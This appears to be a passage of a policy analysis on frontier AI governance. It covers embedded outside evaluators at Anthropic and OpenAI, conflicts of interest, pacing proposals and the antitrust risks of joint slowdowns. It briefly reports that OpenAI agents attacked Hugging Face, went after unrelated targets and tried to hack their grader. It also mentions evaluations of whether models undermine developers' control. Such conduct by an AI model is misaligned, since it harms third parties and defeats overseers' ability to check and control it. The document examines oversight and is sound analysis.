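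The public could not check METR's reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. There is a safety argument for keeping such information secret, but it is also commercially valuable, and readers can't tell which consideration decided each redaction. METR could at least say what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its conclusions depended on them.

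OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a limited task. The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on accounts by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

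| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
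| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI refused.

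This last rule matters most for safety-washing, because the employees are most likely to know where the company's conduct differs from its documents. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the plan may satisfy the White House Accord but does not keep Altman's promise. He was still glad that OpenAI had done it voluntarily.

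An evaluation with a limited scope can still be useful. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI had recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitoring systems, and the two have preliminarily agreed on another such assessment. If OpenAI closes any gaps that METR finds, that will be better evidence of changed conduct than the scores for the White House promises.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who can dismiss them

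METR has said in the past that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it depends on them for access, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges that they have also given it computing credits. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, has a closer financial relationship with the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has little to gain from frightening them. Anthropic admits there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also odd, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire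 declined, but Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts that even METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Auditors who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

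That last point is the most serious, and it applies even more to OpenAI, where Apollo's and Transluce's pilots will end unless the company renews them. An evaluator who hopes for a renewal has a reason to be tactful. Dismissing METR would do Anthropic some harm, because METR could make the dismissal public. But if Anthropic had something damaging to hide, it might accept that harm.

### The Arthur Andersen comparison

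Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks they are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. Karpf argues that without such enforcement, the industry captures its monitors.

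He is particularly worried about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the evaluators earn that much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth of that while working in the same office on the same data, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

The history of Enron complicates Karpf's argument, because Andersen's audits were compulsory. American law required Enron, as a listed company, to have its accounts audited. But Enron chose the auditor and paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of which was for consulting and other work. Government force was present, and it failed because the auditor's income depended on the client's goodwill. So a law that only required AI developers to hire evaluators, as Anthropic's leaked draft would have done while letting the evaluators certify themselves, could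 reproduce the problem. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors and restricted the consulting they could sell to audit clients. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm, though it had separated before the scandal.)

Anthropic proposed several stronger remedies in its June framework. Evaluators could be paid by a common industry fund or the government, and could have to wait before joining a developer. To stop companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. Eventually the government could do the evaluations itself.

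Experimental evidence supports paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The trial suggests that honest auditing depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor, though it does not show which of the changes mattered most, and judging a frontier model is far harder than measuring pollution.

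Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified evaluators, and each new team would have to learn a company's systems from scratch. Using government evaluators would address Gyges's objection about authority, but Karpf's point about salaries applies to them too. Pooled funding is the easiest remedy to adopt because it doesn't need a law. Anthropic's planned $1 billion comes to about $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in six months. If Anthropic put that money into a fund run by an independent board, and its competitors contributed in proportion to revenue, no developer could punish an evaluator by withholding a fee.

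### Signs that a promise binds

The clearest sign that a safety framework binds a company would be that the company acts against its commercial interests because of it. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind postponed a model that was ready to sell, and an outside evaluator confirmed that the framework was the reason, it would be hard to call the framework safety-washing. Companies could make such delays visible by giving an evaluator their planned release dates in advance. If companies keep changing every framework shortly before it would delay a release, critics are right to call the frameworks safety-washing.

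The first evidence of whether outside evaluators bind the companies should come when OpenAI's pilots end, probably by the spring of 2027. Apollo's two reports may well contain findings OpenAI doesn't welcome. If OpenAI then renewed the agreement with wider access, including to employees it had not approved, that would count in its favour, but it would count against OpenAI if only the most agreeable assessors returned.

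Redactions need a different check, since only the company and the evaluator now know what is missing. Anthropic could already invite a government official with a security clearance and no stake in the company to read the full METR report on Anthropic and say publicly which redactions protected the public and which protected the business.

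## Whether safety-minded companies slow the race or speed it

A safety-minded company could keep every promise and satisfy every evaluator, yet still make AI more dangerous by making its rivals hurry. Defenders of such companies believe they do more good than harm because rivals copy their precautions. Critics and defenders are both comparing the actual race with a hypothetical one in which safety-minded researchers did not found or join frontier companies.

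### The race that nobody can observe

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If they had stayed, they might have made OpenAI more careful, or faster. The investors who paid for Anthropic's chips might otherwise have given the money to xAI, or to no AI company at all. Release dates are weak evidence of whether companies speed each other up, because several may release strong models in the same month as a result of getting new chips at about the same time.

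Speeding up the race also doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous. Suppose that without safety-minded companies, dangerously capable AI would arrive in 2032 with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that with them it arrives in 2030 with a 15 percent chance. The companies have sped up the race and still made a catastrophe less likely. But if governments would have used the two extra years to cut the risk from 20 percent to 10, the companies have made a catastrophe more likely.

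In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a careful company could reduce the overall danger from AI compared with a world without that company. Evidence that Anthropic sped up the race would refute him only if the lost time added more danger than the company's precautions removed.

### What rivals copied, and what Anthropic added to the race

The best case for safety-minded companies is that they have limited some releases and that rivals have adopted some of their practices. Anthropic's delay of the first Claude is the oldest example, but its handling of Mythos is a better one. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Anthropic at first gave the model only to trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defences against hackers. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 in the same way. Both companies lost sales as a result, at least for a while.

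However, OpenAI did so at the US government's request, which explains its decision at least as well as Anthropic's example does. Anthropic's caution also helped it commercially, since a limited release made it harder for competitors to train models on Mythos's answers. ProMarket reported that some critics considered the security measures around the model a marketing gimmick.

Amodei describes another way good practices spread. When a recruit tells him that she chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz likes this approach but suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that candidates may praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other employers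 a false idea of its importance.

Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them because of its responsible practices. This supports critics who say that safety talk legitimizes the race, since they predict such recruitment. Some of these recruits would presumably have worked for another AI company, but others might have stayed out of the industry.

The critics' best evidence is Amodei's own admission that a leading company can pull others toward better practices harder, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He also conceded that a company can do this to some extent without leading. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices, and that this is a bad bargain if those practices are still far from adequate.

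Anthropic has probably sped up AI development, because it became another well-funded competitor and now sells some of the best models. It has also spread some useful precautions, though the clearest examples are safety frameworks and other measures that companies can adopt with little sacrifice. Nobody has measured which effect matters more for risk.

Amodei's case for slowing down also suggests that losing time is harmful. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research. He sees no inconsistency between this view and Anthropic's past, because he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models were then so weak that studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about research,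 but legislators didn't need stronger models to start writing laws, and a faster race gave them less time too.

### The September plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In that attack, the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

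He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with governments' help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

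Pacing, as Amodei uses the term, means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Rivals of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backed his call for a slower pace the same day. Elon Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right" (Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*). Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks (Gupta (2026), in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted endorsements of a slower pace from the four biggest AI companies within nine hours.

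The endorsers committed to almost nothing, because none of them specified a speed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that "no one knows what that means", so opponents attack plans nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that may never come. Altman was more concrete, telling *Fortune* that OpenAI might not go public in 2026 because of the safety situation, according to 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026). Anthropic went ahead with its own public offering.

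### What Anthropic does now and what it asks of others

In the November sequel, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation and announced some steps that Anthropic would take alone. The main new idea was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Companies already do this in mundane ways, such as having a model write code that filters data. Amodei thinks no company should go to the extreme of letting a model build its successor without anyone taking part or understanding the result.

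His speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. It would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

| Subject | What Anthropic does alone | What it wants from others |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Gives METR's team employee-like access | A law that requires every frontier developer to do the same |
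| Using new models for AI research | Waits 14 days, as an experiment | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days to begin with |
| Training | Delays one pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks | A government power to block training or release when the risk is unacceptable |
| A common pace among democracies | Nothing yet | Shared standards and limits, with legal protection for the companies that agree on them |
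| China | Nothing | Talks between governments, while export controls on chips stay in place |

No law requires Anthropic to take any of the measures in the middle column. Amodei calls them voluntary first steps that the company hopes to formalize, and Anthropic has already dropped one well-known promise to pause. It could make the 14-day wait more credible by writing it into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow, though it could later amend that framework.

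In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland used a model of AI development with two milestones. At the first, AI can fully automate AI research, and at the second, it can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
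|---|---|---|
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continues throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. All these figures are medians from very wide ranges, and those for the legal wait rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

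Lifland supports Amodei's proposals on risk assessments, testing and evaluators, but he thinks the overall plan is too weak. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI. America's lead over China is far shorter, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has put it at four to six months. So Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

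Amodei could reply that an American pause might give China the lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer, arguing that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have less advanced models to copy and steal. American companies could therefore lose less ground during a pause, though Chinese companies can also make progress by themselves.

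### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

Suppose three developers each spend $2 billion a quarter building a better model, because any company that skips a release loses customers to the other two. If all three agree to skip a release, each saves up to $2 billion and loses no customers. They can also keep charging full price for models that the next release would have made obsolete. Their customers have to wait three months for something better or cheaper.

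An agreement to pause helps whichever company is ahead. If the leader has a four-month advantage and everyone stops for a year, it keeps that lead for an extra year. A competitor outside the agreement could use the year to catch up, so members of a cartel would want the pause to cover that competitor too.

American law is therefore hostile to such agreements. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but automatically condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output. Good intentions may not help. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an assault on the basic policy of antitrust law.

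The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. If each company decides to pause on its own, there is no agreement to prosecute, but Felstead notes that such a pause would achieve little. The Future of Life Institute asked all developers for a six-month pause in 2023, and none paused. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most risk. A pause that works also needs verification and penalties for leaving. Cartels need these too, to stop their members from cheating, and their presence would help prove in court that an illegal agreement existed.

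The fear of prosecution seems to be real. Just Security reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum have not discussed how to counter distillation by Chinese companies because of antitrust concerns. The members could use this fear as an excuse, but they have an obvious interest in stopping others from copying their models.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead thinks its lawyers might well advise against it.

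### The proposed antitrust exemption

Congress was already considering an exemption when Amodei asked for legal help. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would let companies share information about security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain risks, including weapons of mass destruction, theft by China, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself.

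Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they would not have to wait for an answer. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose, although the bill allows other motives to play an "insubstantial" part.

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and never mentions agreements to delay models. It also says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but the clause prohibiting them refers only to the part on sharing information. A price-fixing scheme would presumably fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway. A boycott might be harder to judge, for instance if three companies refused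 to work with a fourth because they considered it reckless.

The Senate bill has two larger weaknesses. The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret, so customers might never learn about an agreement that had raised their prices. And the department could stop a joint delay only if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay would probably increase the security risks overall. A sincere delay could therefore greatly damage competition for a tiny gain in safety and remain legal. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), also required notice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and let both agencies seek to stop companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The Senate bill also sets no limit on how long a delay may last.

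Critics on the left and right attacked the companies' requests for an antitrust exemption. In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the appeal "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leaders. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

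For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them as safety measures.

The bill's defenders reply that guidance would not be enough. The Just Security article, by members of the Law Reform Institute who advised the sponsors, argues that guidance cannot stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. It also gives an example of a delay that would help the public. The government now asks developers for 30 days to examine a new model before release. Several companies might be willing to give it 90, but each fears losing customers to the others if it does so alone. The article also argues that the burden of proof,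 the notice and the threat of an injunction make abuse highly unlikely.

Support for the bill extends well beyond the companies. Google was the only frontier developer among the supporters Banks's office quoted. The others included Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which both sponsored SB 1047, and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Several of them mentioned only information sharing, so they may not all want joint delays.

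Felstead offers the best solution to the dispute, which is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach certain dangerous capabilities. Developers would then be obeying a law and would hardly need an exemption, and officials would set the terms in public. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon, which is the main argument for an exemption in the meantime. A compromise could require public notices, restore the House's test for anticompetitive conduct, and end each delay after 90 days unless the Justice Department renewed it.

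### Whether companies should set the pace

Dave Karpf objects to the whole approach. He believes Amodei means what he says, but argues that his moral concerns are unreliable when they conflict with Anthropic's interests. In September, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and was not worried enough to delay its share sale. He thought all three of Amodei's steps would benefit the company, and that Anthropic would revise them as soon as they got in its way. He would rather the government set the rules, and cited former FTC chair Lina Khan's view that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

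Karpf is right that a company should not choose its own speed limit, especially when it can change the limit later. His claim that every proposal favours Anthropic is less convincing. Competitors could overtake Anthropic while it waited 14 days or held back a training run, and nobody has promised to wait with it. By November, Amodei was also asking for a law that agencies would enforce and that would let states set stricter rules, which answers part of the complaint, although he was still proposing most of the terms.

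### Telling a sincere slowdown from a protective one

Amodei wants the waiting period to cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", but its effect on competition depends on which models they are compared with. If the comparison is with each company's own previous model, every company waits and the ranking stays much the same. If it is with the best model on the market, only the leader has to wait, so a leader that wanted protection would oppose that wording.

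How companies use unreleased models is just as important. A developer that delays a release but keeps using the model for its own research may come out of the slowdown further ahead. Evaluators inside the companies could check for this if they can see which models researchers are using. A sincere slowdown would restrict internal research at least as strictly as sales.

Prices are easier for outsiders to watch. A slowdown meant to prevent dangerous capabilities gives companies no reason to stop making existing models cheaper. If prices for the same quality had been falling quickly and then suddenly stopped falling at every company in the agreement, the Justice Department should investigate. A chip shortage could have the same effect, so the department would need to compare these companies with developers outside the agreement.

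Companies that sincerely agreed to a delay would also state in advance which test results would end it, and let someone without a financial stake judge those results. They would spend much of the time and computing they saved on safety research, and evaluators could publish the amounts. If the delay ended whenever an outside competitor got close, regardless of the test results, it would look more like a way to protect their lead.

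Whether companies prefer a law or an exemption would also help show their motives. A developer that wants a slowdown for safety should prefer a binding law that covers its careless rivals, even if officials write it. A developer that lobbies hard for permission to make private agreements but then resists a law with the same limits would justify Ferguson's suspicion. Congress could test this with a bill that grants the exemption for a year and then replaces it with a waiting period set by law.
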